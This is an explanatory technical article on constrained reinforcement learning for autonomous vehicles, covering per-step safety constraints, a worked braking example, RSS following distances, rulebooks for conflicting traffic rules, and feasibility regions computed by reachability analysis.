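# Constrained reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: discounted return with a safety constraint at every future step

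## What problem is the driving policy asked to solve?

In constrained reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to do a task well while staying within fixed limits. In autonomous driving, the task is to get somewhere quickly and comfortably, and the main limit is that the vehicle must not hit anything. One strict way to express this limit mathematically is to require that some function of the vehicle's situation stay at or below zero now and at every later step, indefinitely. The aim of training is to find the driving policy that collects the most reward among all those that meet this condition.

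### States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the vehicle is in a state $s$, a list of numbers describing the situation. The driving software picks an action $a$, such as a braking force or a steering angle, and the vehicle moves to a new state according to a rule called the dynamics. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step. Together, these form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that bears on the future. A state that listed positions without speeds would not be Markov, since a parked car and a car moving at 30 m/s can be in the same position but have different futures.

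*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a highway example. The software receives 30 numbers: the relative position and velocity of six surrounding vehicles, the car's own velocity and heading, and its sideways distance to both road edges and to the target lane. Its actions are a steering angle and an acceleration. The reward falls as the car departs from a reference speed and a reference lane.

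A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps each state to an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, trained by adjusting its parameters. Many learning algorithms alternate between estimating from experience how well the present policy performs and using that estimate to choose a better one, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues describe in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

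The usual measure of how well a policy drives is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards in which the reward $i$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^i$. It includes future rewards because an action that earns a high reward now may lead to a bad situation later. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

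### The problem in full

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the constrained problem in a form that, with $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\text{init}}}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\, r(s_{t+i},a_{t+i})\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_{t+i+1}=f(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}),\qquad h(s_{t+i})\le 0,\qquad i=0,1,2,\dots$$

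Here $t$ is the present step and $i$ counts steps ahead of it. The maximum is over policies, so each action in the sum is the one $\pi$ assigns to the state at that step. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting states drawn from the distribution $d_{\text{init}}$. The dynamics function $f$ appears among the conditions because a policy can affect future states only through its actions.

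The constraint function $h$ is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The problem is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep $h \le 0$ at every future step. A single violation at step 4,000 rules out a policy, however high its return. Extra clearance doesn't count in a policy's favor, since $h=-1$ and $h=-50$ both satisfy the constraint. The discount factor $\gamma$ applies to the rewards but not to $h$, so a violation a minute away disqualifies a policy just as surely as one on the next step.

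This version assumes deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but traffic is random. For random dynamics, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) requires the condition to hold at every time step "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Its driving example is a minimum distance to other objects, which in the notation above is $h(s) = d_{\text{safe}} - \text{distance}(s)$.

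### An emergency stop as a worked example

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a task small enough to work through by hand. A car approaches a stationary obstacle. The state has two numbers, the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. The action is an acceleration $a$ between −10 and 0 m/s², so the car can brake or coast and can neither speed up nor steer. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, which gives the dynamics

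$$d_{t+1}=d_t-0.1\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.1\,a_t .$$

The reward is $r=-a^2$. Squaring penalizes hard braking disproportionately. One step at 10 m/s² incurs a penalty of 100, while ten steps at 1 m/s² reduce speed by the same amount for a total penalty of 10. The constraint function is $h=-d$, so $h \le 0$ means the car has not passed through the obstacle. Yang and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$ for their reinforcement learning policies.

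Without the constraint, the best policy is never to brake. Every reward is $-a^2$, which is at most zero, so no policy can have a return above zero. Coasting for ever, with $a=0$ at each step, has a return of zero, and any policy that brakes has a lower one. A coasting car that starts 20 m away at 10 m/s covers a metre per step, so it reaches $d=0$ at step 20 and $d=-1$ one step later. Neither the rewards nor the dynamics account for the collision. Changing the discount factor does not help, because for any $\gamma$ above zero every term in the sum is still at most zero.

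The table compares three policies from that same start, at $\gamma=0.99$. The figures follow directly from the equations above.

| Policy | What happens | Discounted return | Keeps $d \ge 0$ throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | Reaches the obstacle at 10 m/s | 0 | No |
| Brake steadily at about 2.56 m/s² | Stops at $d=0$ after 39 steps | −213 | Yes |
| Brake at the full 10 m/s² | Stops 14.5 m short after 10 steps | −956 | Yes |

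The policy that crashes has the highest return, so all of the safety in this task comes from the constraint. The constraint rules out the crash, and among the policies that remain, the return is higher for a gentle stop than for a violent one. The steady-braking policy's return of −213 is not the optimum, because a policy that varies its braking can do better.

Two features of the example matter for larger problems. First, the gentle stop ends with the bumper touching the obstacle, because the reward gives no credit for leaving a gap and $h=-d$ doesn't require one. The policies that Yang and colleagues trained also move towards the corner of the state space where distance and speed both reach zero. Second, the problem has no solution from some starting states. A full stop from 10 m/s takes 5.5 m in this model, so no policy can satisfy the constraint if the car starts 5 m away at that speed.

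### Why there is no last step

Knox and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning for driving normally uses episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end. Yang and colleagues nevertheless give the constraint an infinite horizon because, they argue, a real control task continues without end. A car has to stop before its journey can end, and a constraint that expires at some step $N$ does not require it to. Such a constraint allows the car to be a metre from a wall at full speed at step $N$.

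The braking task shows how a constraint that covers only a few future steps can let the car brake too late. Suppose a planner requires $d \ge 0$ for only the next five steps and otherwise brakes as little as possible. Approaching at 10 m/s, it still coasts at a distance of 5 m, because five more steps of coasting bring the car to $d=0$, which the constraint permits. At 4 m it brakes fully, and the car covers exactly 4 m over the next five steps. Every check up to this point has passed, but stopping takes 5.5 m, so the car reaches the obstacle at 5 m/s. Yang and colleagues show a controller with a five-step horizon failing in the same way, putting off braking until it can no longer avoid the collision.

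For a stationary obstacle, a finite horizon is enough if it is longer than the longest time the car could need to stop. When other vehicles move, merge and brake, it is much harder to determine how many steps are enough. An infinite horizon avoids having to choose a number, but it creates infinitely many constraints, which no computer can check one by one.

An infinite sum of rewards may also be infinite. A policy that collects a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite return, and two infinite returns cannot be compared. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, the discounted sum converges. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

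### Why safety is not one more reward term

The obvious way to fix the braking task is to add a large negative reward for hitting the obstacle. Much driving research takes this approach. For instance, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses a single reward that penalizes closeness to obstacles, departures from the desired speed, accelerating or braking, and changing lanes, with a weight for each penalty.

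Whoever picks the weights decides, knowingly or not, how much convenience is worth one collision. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms. A penalty of 100 is severe if the rewards for a whole trip total 10, but trivial if they total 5,000.

Knox and colleagues looked at what exchange rates researchers had in fact chosen. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, of which nine allowed the following comparison. One trajectory is a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination. The other is a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. What the car gained by driving, or saved by not standing still, outweighed the penalty.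 They then calculated how often a policy could crash and still score as well as staying parked, and none of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

This is good evidence that hand-set weights go wrong without anybody noticing, but weaker evidence for using constraints. Knox and colleagues treat the failures as errors of reward design, and they hold that under a correctly weighted reward, a fuel saving would seldom outweigh a collision.

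Keeping reward and safety separate removes the need to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Fischer and colleagues say that a constrained formulation "allows a clear separation of reward and safety signals". Their own reward depends on speed and lane and has no collision term, while a separate cost covers closeness to other vehicles. The safety requirement itself also favours separation. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that whether a car is in collision depends only on its current state, not on its history or on chance. A function of $s$ alone can therefore express it.

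Some researchers would object in principle to adding a second function. The reward hypothesis, associated with the computer scientist Rich Sutton, holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture any goal, which would make a second function unnecessary. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) replies that most problems people want to solve are easiest to state with several objectives. One of its examples is the software of an autonomous car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Even when several objectives make a problem easier to state, some single reward might produce the same policy. Whether one would is a mathematical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

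Separating the safety constraint from the reward also has drawbacks. A reward with penalties ranks every policy from every state, even when a collision is unavoidable and a slow impact is better than a fast one. The constrained problem has no solution in such states and, taken literally, gives no guidance. The constraint also covers only the dangers the designer wrote into $h$. In the braking task, where $h=-d$, a car following too closely could hit the braking car from behind and the constraint would still be satisfied.

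### Where the formulation came from

The condition $h(s)\le 0$ comes from optimal control, the engineering field that deals with computing the best inputs to a system whose equations of motion are known. Limits on the state are standard there, and their most familiar practical use is in model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller measures the current state, predicts the motion over the next $N$ steps, and computes the sequence of actions that minimises a cost while keeping $h \le 0$ along the prediction. It applies only the first action, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Because the prediction stops at step $N$, designers often add a terminal constraint, a stricter condition on the last predicted state that replaces constraints on all later steps. In the braking task, it could require that at step $N$ the car still has room to stop.

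Model predictive control is widely used to plan the motion of autonomous vehicles, according to Fischer and colleagues, but the calculation has to finish within each time step. Planners therefore often simplify the problem around the previous solution, and may miss a better manoeuvre that is very different from that solution. Reinforcement learning does the optimisation during training, before deployment, so on the road the computer only has to evaluate the finished policy.

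Constraints entered the theory of Markov decision processes from operations research. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) already posed the basic problem of maximising one expected discounted reward subject to inequalities on others. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) gave the field its common framework. Routledge, the publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* surveys decisions in telephone, data and cable television networks, such as choosing another route when the direct one is unavailable. His constraints limit an expected total cost, which suits a network because it can lose some packets and still work well.

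Researchers in safe reinforcement learning adopted the CMDP and its budgets, and driving researchers then did the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) cites constrained or otherwise safety-oriented learning methods for lane changing, lane keeping, speed control and intersection management. The expected-cost form remains the default. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) uses it to meet the safety requirements of driving, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes it as the usual model for safe reinforcement learning in general.

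Zhao and colleagues argued in 2023 that this default fits driving badly because many critical limits apply at each instant. They treated problems with a hard constraint at every step as a separate class, called state-wise constrained Markov decision processes. Yang and colleagues' formulation belongs to this class. It combines the constraint on each state from optimal control with the discounted, infinite sum of rewards from reinforcement learning. In their braking experiments, they compare MPC controllers and learned policies under the same constraints.

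## What can the constraint function say about driving?

The constraint function in the braking task, $h=-d$, concerns one obstacle. A car on a public road must meet many requirements at once, and most of them can be written in the same form. The designer sets $h$ to the difference between a quantity and its limit, choosing the sign so that $h$ is positive when the limit is violated. For example, a speed limit of 50 km/h, about 13.9 m/s, gives $h = v - 13.9$.

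Constraints for keeping clear of other road users must account for the length and width of vehicles. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow*, cover each car or bicycle with two circles and each pedestrian with one. Two circles touch when the distance between their centres equals the sum of their radii. Each pairing of a circle on the controlled car with one on another road user therefore gives one constraint, for a total of four for a neighbouring car and two for a pedestrian. (Their sign convention is the reverse of the one here, so positive means safe.) Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, separate safe from unsafe states by speed limits, by how far the car's heading deviates, and by time to collision, the time two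 vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed.

| Requirement | $h(s)$ | What the state must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Do not touch another road user | sum of the two radii − distance between centres | Positions and headings of both |
| Stay on the road | circle's radius − distance from its centre to the edge | Own position, location of the edge |
| Obey the speed limit | speed − limit | Own speed, limit in force |
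| Keep time to collision above $T$ | $T$ − gap ÷ closing speed, while the gap is closing | Gap, both speeds |

To join several requirements into one, take the largest value:

$$h(s)=\max\{h_1(s),\,h_2(s),\dots,h_n(s)\}$$

The maximum is zero or negative only if every term is. With a sum, a large negative term could offset a violation in another term. A car with 20 m of spare gap that is 5 m/s over the speed limit would score −20 + 5 = −15 and pass, whereas the maximum is 5 and the car fails. The terms' different units affect the size of the maximum but not its sign, so a training method that uses the size of $h$ needs the terms on comparable scales.

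Some rules apply only under a condition. Jiang and colleagues attach a constraint to the centre of the stop line and switch it on only while the light is red. The rule is satisfied if the light is not red or the car is clear of the line. This "or" can be written as a minimum, since $\min(h_1,h_2)\le 0$ whenever $h_1$ or $h_2$ is zero or negative. The German no-overtaking rule in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same form, since the car must stay in the rightmost lane where the sign applies.

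### Rules about the past and the future

*Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) translates Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code into logic. The rule requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap before moving off. A car one metre past the line, moving at 3 m/s, may have stopped properly and set off again, or it may have rolled straight through. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so any function of only position and speed has the same value whether or not the car stopped.

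Adding the missing history to the state solves this. A variable $m$ is 0 on the approach and changes to 1 when the car comes to rest behind the line. The constraint is then positive whenever the car is past the line with $m=0$. If the stop must last a certain time, such as the one second in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), $m$ becomes a timer.

Speed limits need memory too, because the sign is out of view soon after the car passes it. For *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and tested driving software against them in simulation. Standard planners reached their destination without breaking the rule under test in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. These planners had no explicit access to the signs, so the result mostly reflects missing information. The team then retrained one planner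 on rule-abiding drives and gave it an input that stores the sign in force and its posted value. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the memory from that of the new training data.

*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, to express requirements such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". A constraint on every state can express any "always" requirement, but it can't express "eventually" without a deadline. Even if a car waits at the junction forever, at every moment it could still turn left later, so it is never in a state that violates the requirement. "Turn left within 60 seconds" can be written as an ordinary constraint if the state includes a clock. Without a deadline, the incentive to reach the destination has to come from the reward.

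### How much distance to the car in front?

Some of the functions in the table allow obviously unsafe situations. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 2 m apart, satisfy any limit on time to collision because they are not closing on each other, but the second car will hit the lead car if the lead car brakes. A useful following distance has to account for what the lead car might do next. The best-known formula comes from the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye.

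The formula follows from one bad scenario. The lead car, at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ until it stops. The following car, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ throughout that time. Afterwards it brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The following car covers three distances' worth of terms, and the lead car's stopping distance is subtracted:

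- While the follower has yet to react, it travels $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2$. The first term is the distance at its original speed and the second is the extra from accelerating.
- Its speed is then $v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}}$. A vehicle braking steadily from speed $v$ at rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, so it travels a further $(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2/2a_{\text{min,brake}}$.
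- Meanwhile the lead car moves forward by $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$, which reduces the gap needed.

Together these give the minimum safe distance, set to zero if the expression is negative:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s². If the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s², the required distance is 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 = 83.2 m, or 2.8 seconds of driving. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the follower brakes half as hard as the lead car. If both braked at 8 m/s², 21 m would be enough.

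As a constraint function, this is $h(s)=d_{\min}(v_r,v_f)-\text{gap}$. It uses only the present gap and speeds, but combined with a rule for responding when the gap becomes too short, it prevents rear-end collisions at all later times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this by induction. Before the follower can hit the lead car, the gap must fall below $d_{\min}$. At that point the follower must respond as in the scenario, and $d_{\min}$ is long enough for that response to prevent a collision. Either the gap becomes safe again or the follower stops, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify that a formal version of the model for cars in the same lane is free of collisions.

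In RSS, however, a gap below $d_{\min}$ is a "dangerous situation" that requires the car to respond, not a failure. If another driver cuts in 40 m ahead at 30 m/s, $h$ jumps from below zero to about 43, although the follower has done nothing wrong. Other drivers can therefore make it impossible to satisfy $h\le0$ in every state.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the follower has the better brakes, a case that the original proof excludes by assumption. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking, even if the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's. If the follower above brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, while the correction that Koopman and colleagues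 propose gives 2.4 m.

### Assumptions about other road users

No following distance protects a car from every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Any of these could swerve into it, and it would have no room to avoid a collision. Forbidding such positions, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They want the car never to cause an accident, and to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

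The parameters define what counts as reasonable. The example assumes that the lead car will not brake harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 94 m. With only 83 m, and everything else as bad as the scenario allows, the follower hits the stationary lead car at about 9.5 m/s. Setting $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ to infinity removes the assumption, but it treats every car ahead as already stationary and increases the required gap to 139 m.

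*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes another way to limit what other road users are assumed to do. Some planners calculate everywhere other road users could go, but leave out any move for which the other party would be solely responsible. With either approach, $h\le0$ means that the car is safe as long as others stay within the assumed limits.

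Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog, the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles are still in development, so no federal standard provides the values yet.

Other people also react to the car. For example, a car that slows near a crosswalk makes a pedestrian more likely to step out (Wongpiromsarn, 2026, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*). A prediction that ignores these reactions will be wrong about which states the car will visit.

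### The car only has an estimate of its state

The constraint applies to the true state $s$, but the software evaluates $h$ on an estimate of $s$ from its sensors. Small errors in this estimate matter at high speed. If the lead car in the example is doing 29 m/s and the sensors measure 30 m/s, the computed safe distance is 3.7 m too short. If the autonomous car underestimates its own speed by 1 m/s, the distance is 8.5 m too short.

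If the estimate of $h$ can be wrong by at most $e$, requiring the estimate to stay at or below $-e$ ensures that the true $h$ stays at or below 0. Koopman and colleagues doubt that such bounds exist. Sensor errors follow a probability distribution, so a run of bad readings always has some chance of causing a crash, and the car must make braking decisions too quickly to average out the errors. They argue that choosing a "worst case" that holds only with some probability hides this risk without removing it.

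Braking ability is even harder to know than speed. It depends on tyres, brake temperature, slope and the patch of road under each wheel. A lead car may brake on a cleared strip while the car behind it, slightly to one side, is on ice. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for two cars at 25 m/s and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on their assumptions about braking.

They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe following distance for each. The car selects the set that matches its surroundings and uses that distance. Each proof holds within its set, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one. This makes the risk easier to examine, but a car that mistakes ice for dry road will still follow much too closely.

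### When two rules cannot both hold

Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane, the car is too close to stop, and the only way around crosses a double solid line. If $h$ is the maximum of a collision term and a line-crossing term, it becomes positive whatever the car does. The constrained problem then has no solution, even though crossing the line is better than crashing.

One answer is to write exceptions into the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion and places exceptions in the premise. The line rule would then apply only when the lane ahead is clear. This keeps the form $h\le0$, but somebody has to foresee every exception. Streetsblog gives the examples of a police officer waving traffic through against the signal and a construction worker directing cars around an obstruction.

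The other answer is to rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a whole trajectory violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might measure how long the car was over the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less.

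In the obstacle example, swerving violates the line rule more but the higher-ranked collision rule less, so the car swerves. Censi and colleagues leave some pairs of rules unranked, such as staying in lane and keeping well clear of an obstacle, so that developers or local regulations can rank them later. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead sorts all rules into groups and ranks every group, which makes any two rules comparable.

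Rulebooks differ from hard constraints mainly in that they have "*no* concept of infeasibility", as Censi and colleagues put it. A car facing only bad outcomes must still choose one. Take a rulebook with two ranks, in which the upper rule measures how far $h$ rises above zero and the lower one measures lost reward. If some trajectory keeps $h\le0$, this rulebook and the constrained problem select the same trajectory. If none does, the rulebook still selects the one with the smallest violation.

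People have to choose the ranking, and some choices are contentious. In another of their examples, a car must either hit an obstacle or swerve into an oncoming car. They rank avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. A ranking by expected injuries could lead to a different choice. Some conflicts also have no obvious order. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic may both raise the risk of an accident.

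### Do strict constraints stop traffic?

A common worry is that a car with rigid safety limits will hardly move. Koopman and colleagues note that a child could run out from behind any car parked along a street, but if cars always drove as though a child were about to, the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly point out that, in dense traffic, a car may never change lanes if it waits until nobody else has to adjust.

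The minimum distance in the RSS formula depends strongly on the values put into it. The table gives this distance at 30 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before. It also gives the number of cars per hour that one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly that distance.

| Follower's braking | Lead car's braking | Distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | about 1,700 |
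| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | about 1,200 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 139 m | about 750 |

Defenders of RSS reply that its assumptions exist to prevent overcaution. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up paper, lists agile driving that does not block traffic among the model's goals. For example, the junction rules allow a car without right of way to merge as long as the car with priority can stop in time. The table supports the reply only in part. With follower braking of 5 m/s², the following distance is close to the two-second gap that, according to Koopman and colleagues, some driver-assistance systems use. With 4 m/s² it is 40% longer, and a regulator could reasonably choose either value.

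Ranked rules can cause the same problem. The predicted risk of a collision is almost never exactly zero, so if avoiding collisions ranks first, the car will give up any amount of progress for a tiny reduction in risk. Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule a threshold. All trajectories whose risk is below the threshold count as equally acceptable, and the car chooses between them using lower-ranked rules such as travel time. This is again very similar to requiring $h\le0$, where $h$ is the risk minus the threshold.

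Stopping is not always safe either. A stationary car obeys the speed limit, stays on the road and hits nothing, so it meets nearly every requirement in the first table, but it may be blocking an ambulance. According to Streetsblog, the US road-safety regulator has warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A constraint could in principle forbid this, but the state would have to include the emergency vehicle and the path it needs.

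## From which states can the constraint be kept for ever?

In the braking task, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m from the obstacle, satisfies the constraint, since $h=-15$, but it cannot avoid a crash. Braking fully, at 10 m/s², it reaches the obstacle in about a second, still moving at roughly 10 m/s. Throughout that second $h$ stays at or below zero, so checking $h$ gives no warning. Yang and colleagues use the term "infeasibility phenomenon" for a policy running into such a state, where no action can prevent a later violation.

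From speed $v$, a car braking at 10 m/s² needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop, so the curve $d=v^2/20$ separates the states in which the car can still stop from those in which it can't. A car at 20 m/s needs 20 m and a car at 30 m/s needs 45 m. This formula assumes continuous motion. In the model's 0.1-second steps, braking affects the distance only from the following step, which adds $v/20$ metres. The exact stopping distances are therefore 5.5 m from 10 m/s, 21 m from 20 m/s and 46.5 m from 30 m/s. Yang and colleagues use the simpler formula, and the difference matters only for states close to the curve.

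### Feasible states and feasible regions

A state is feasible if at least one policy starting there can keep $h\le0$ for ever. The feasible states form the maximum feasible region, which in the braking task is the set of states with $d\ge v^2/20$. The dynamics and the constraint determine the region's shape, and the reward does not affect it. Weaker braking shrinks the region. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s.

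Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which that policy keeps the constraint. A policy that always brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. If the car is 10 m from the obstacle at that speed, its state is feasible because harder braking would prevent a collision, but under this policy the car will hit the obstacle. The feasible region of the policy that never brakes contains only states in which the car is standing still.

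Trained policies can also violate the constraint from feasible states, even in a task this small. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained policies for a version of the braking task with five learning methods and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Policies from two of the methods stopped in time from all 15, so all of those states were feasible. Policies from the other three methods failed to stop in time from at least one.

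Yang and colleagues arrive at the maximum feasible region less directly. Planners and training algorithms usually replace the constraints on all future steps with a substitute constraint $g$ that covers only a few, and might, for example, require $h\le0$ for the next five steps. The substitute may differ from $h$ as long as it is at least as strict at the present step. Yang and colleagues call a state "endlessly feasible" under $g$ if the substitute problem has a solution there and still has one at every later step, whichever solution the algorithm picks each time. The definition has to cover every choice of solution because the algorithm chooses by reward, and in the braking task the solution that brakes least has the highest reward.

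Each choice of $g$ gives its own region, and Yang and colleagues define the maximum feasible region as the union of all of them. Their Theorem 4.2.1 then states that this union contains exactly the states from which some policy keeps $h\le0$ for ever. The proof is short:

- Suppose a state is in the union. Then some $g$ and some policy exist such that the car satisfies $g$ at every step. Since $g$ is at least as strict as $h$ at the present step, the car satisfies $h\le0$ at every step as well.
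- Suppose instead that some policy keeps $h\le0$ for ever. Take $g$ to be $h$ itself, applied to all infinitely many future steps. The state is endlessly feasible under this $g$, so it is in the union.

The theorem implies that no constraint can stop the car that is 15 m away at 20 m/s from crashing. It also implies that for every state from which a crash can be avoided, some constraint will avoid it, so a designer whose controller crashes from feasible states can look for a better $g$. The theorem doesn't help to find one, because the $g$ in its proof is the same endless list that nobody can check.

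### One number in place of an endless list

A feasibility function $F$ makes the list manageable. One way to build $F$ is to follow a policy from state $s$ and reduce its whole future to a single number that is zero or negative exactly when the policy never violates the constraint. Yang and colleagues describe three such functions. In the table, $c(s)$ is 1 if $h(s)>0$ and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and $F'$ is the value of $F$ at the next state. The last two columns apply the functions to a car that brakes fully from 10 m/s, with $\gamma=0.99$.

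| Function | Definition | Recursion | Start at 6 m | Start at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed violation cost | $\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)$ | $F=c+\gamma F'$ | 0 | 92.3 |
| Worst future violation | $\max_t h(s_t)$ | $F=\max(h,F')$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constraint decay function | $\gamma^N$ | $F=c+(1-c)\gamma F'$ | 0 | 0.92 |

Starting at 6 m, the car stops at $d=0.5$. Starting at 5 m, it first violates the constraint at step 8 and stops at $d=-0.5$, since the dynamics do not model the collision. All three functions are positive at the 5 m start, although $h=-5$ there.

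The functions work because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, the largest value of $h$ is at most zero only if every value is, and $\gamma^N$ is zero only if no violation ever occurs, which makes $N$ infinite.

The recursions let a program compute the functions without following a trajectory to infinity. For the worst violation, the recursion sets the worst value from now on to the larger of the present value and the worst value from the next state on. The program can start from a guess for $F$ in every state and apply the recursion until the values settle. It doesn't need the equations of motion, only a record of which state followed which. Both the true function and a large constant in every state satisfy the worst-violation recursion, so learning methods add a discount factor to it.

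So far $F$ describes one given policy. To describe the best that any policy could do, the recursion takes the smallest next value over all actions:

$$F^*(s)=\max\left\{h(s),\;\min_a F^*(s')\right\}$$

The states with $F^*(s)\le0$ form the maximum feasible region. Control engineers call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, after the differential equation that $F^*$ satisfies in continuous time. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) brought it into constrained reinforcement learning in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using it to constrain a policy that also maximises reward. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines a feasible state the same way.

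In the braking task, $F^*$ can be computed without iteration. Full braking is always the safest action, and the distance shrinks until the car stops, so $h$ takes its worst value when the car stops, which gives $F^*=-d+v^2/20$. The minimum following distance in the RSS model also reduces to $v^2/20$ if the car in front is stationary, the response time is zero and the car brakes at 10 m/s².

$F^*$ also determines which actions a policy may take. An action is acceptable if the next state is still feasible, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that a policy restricted to such actions never leaves the region. At 10 m/s in the 0.1-second model, the choice narrows as the obstacle gets closer:

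- At 6.5 m or more, every action is acceptable, including coasting.
- At 6 m, the car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder.
- At 5.5 m, only full braking is acceptable.

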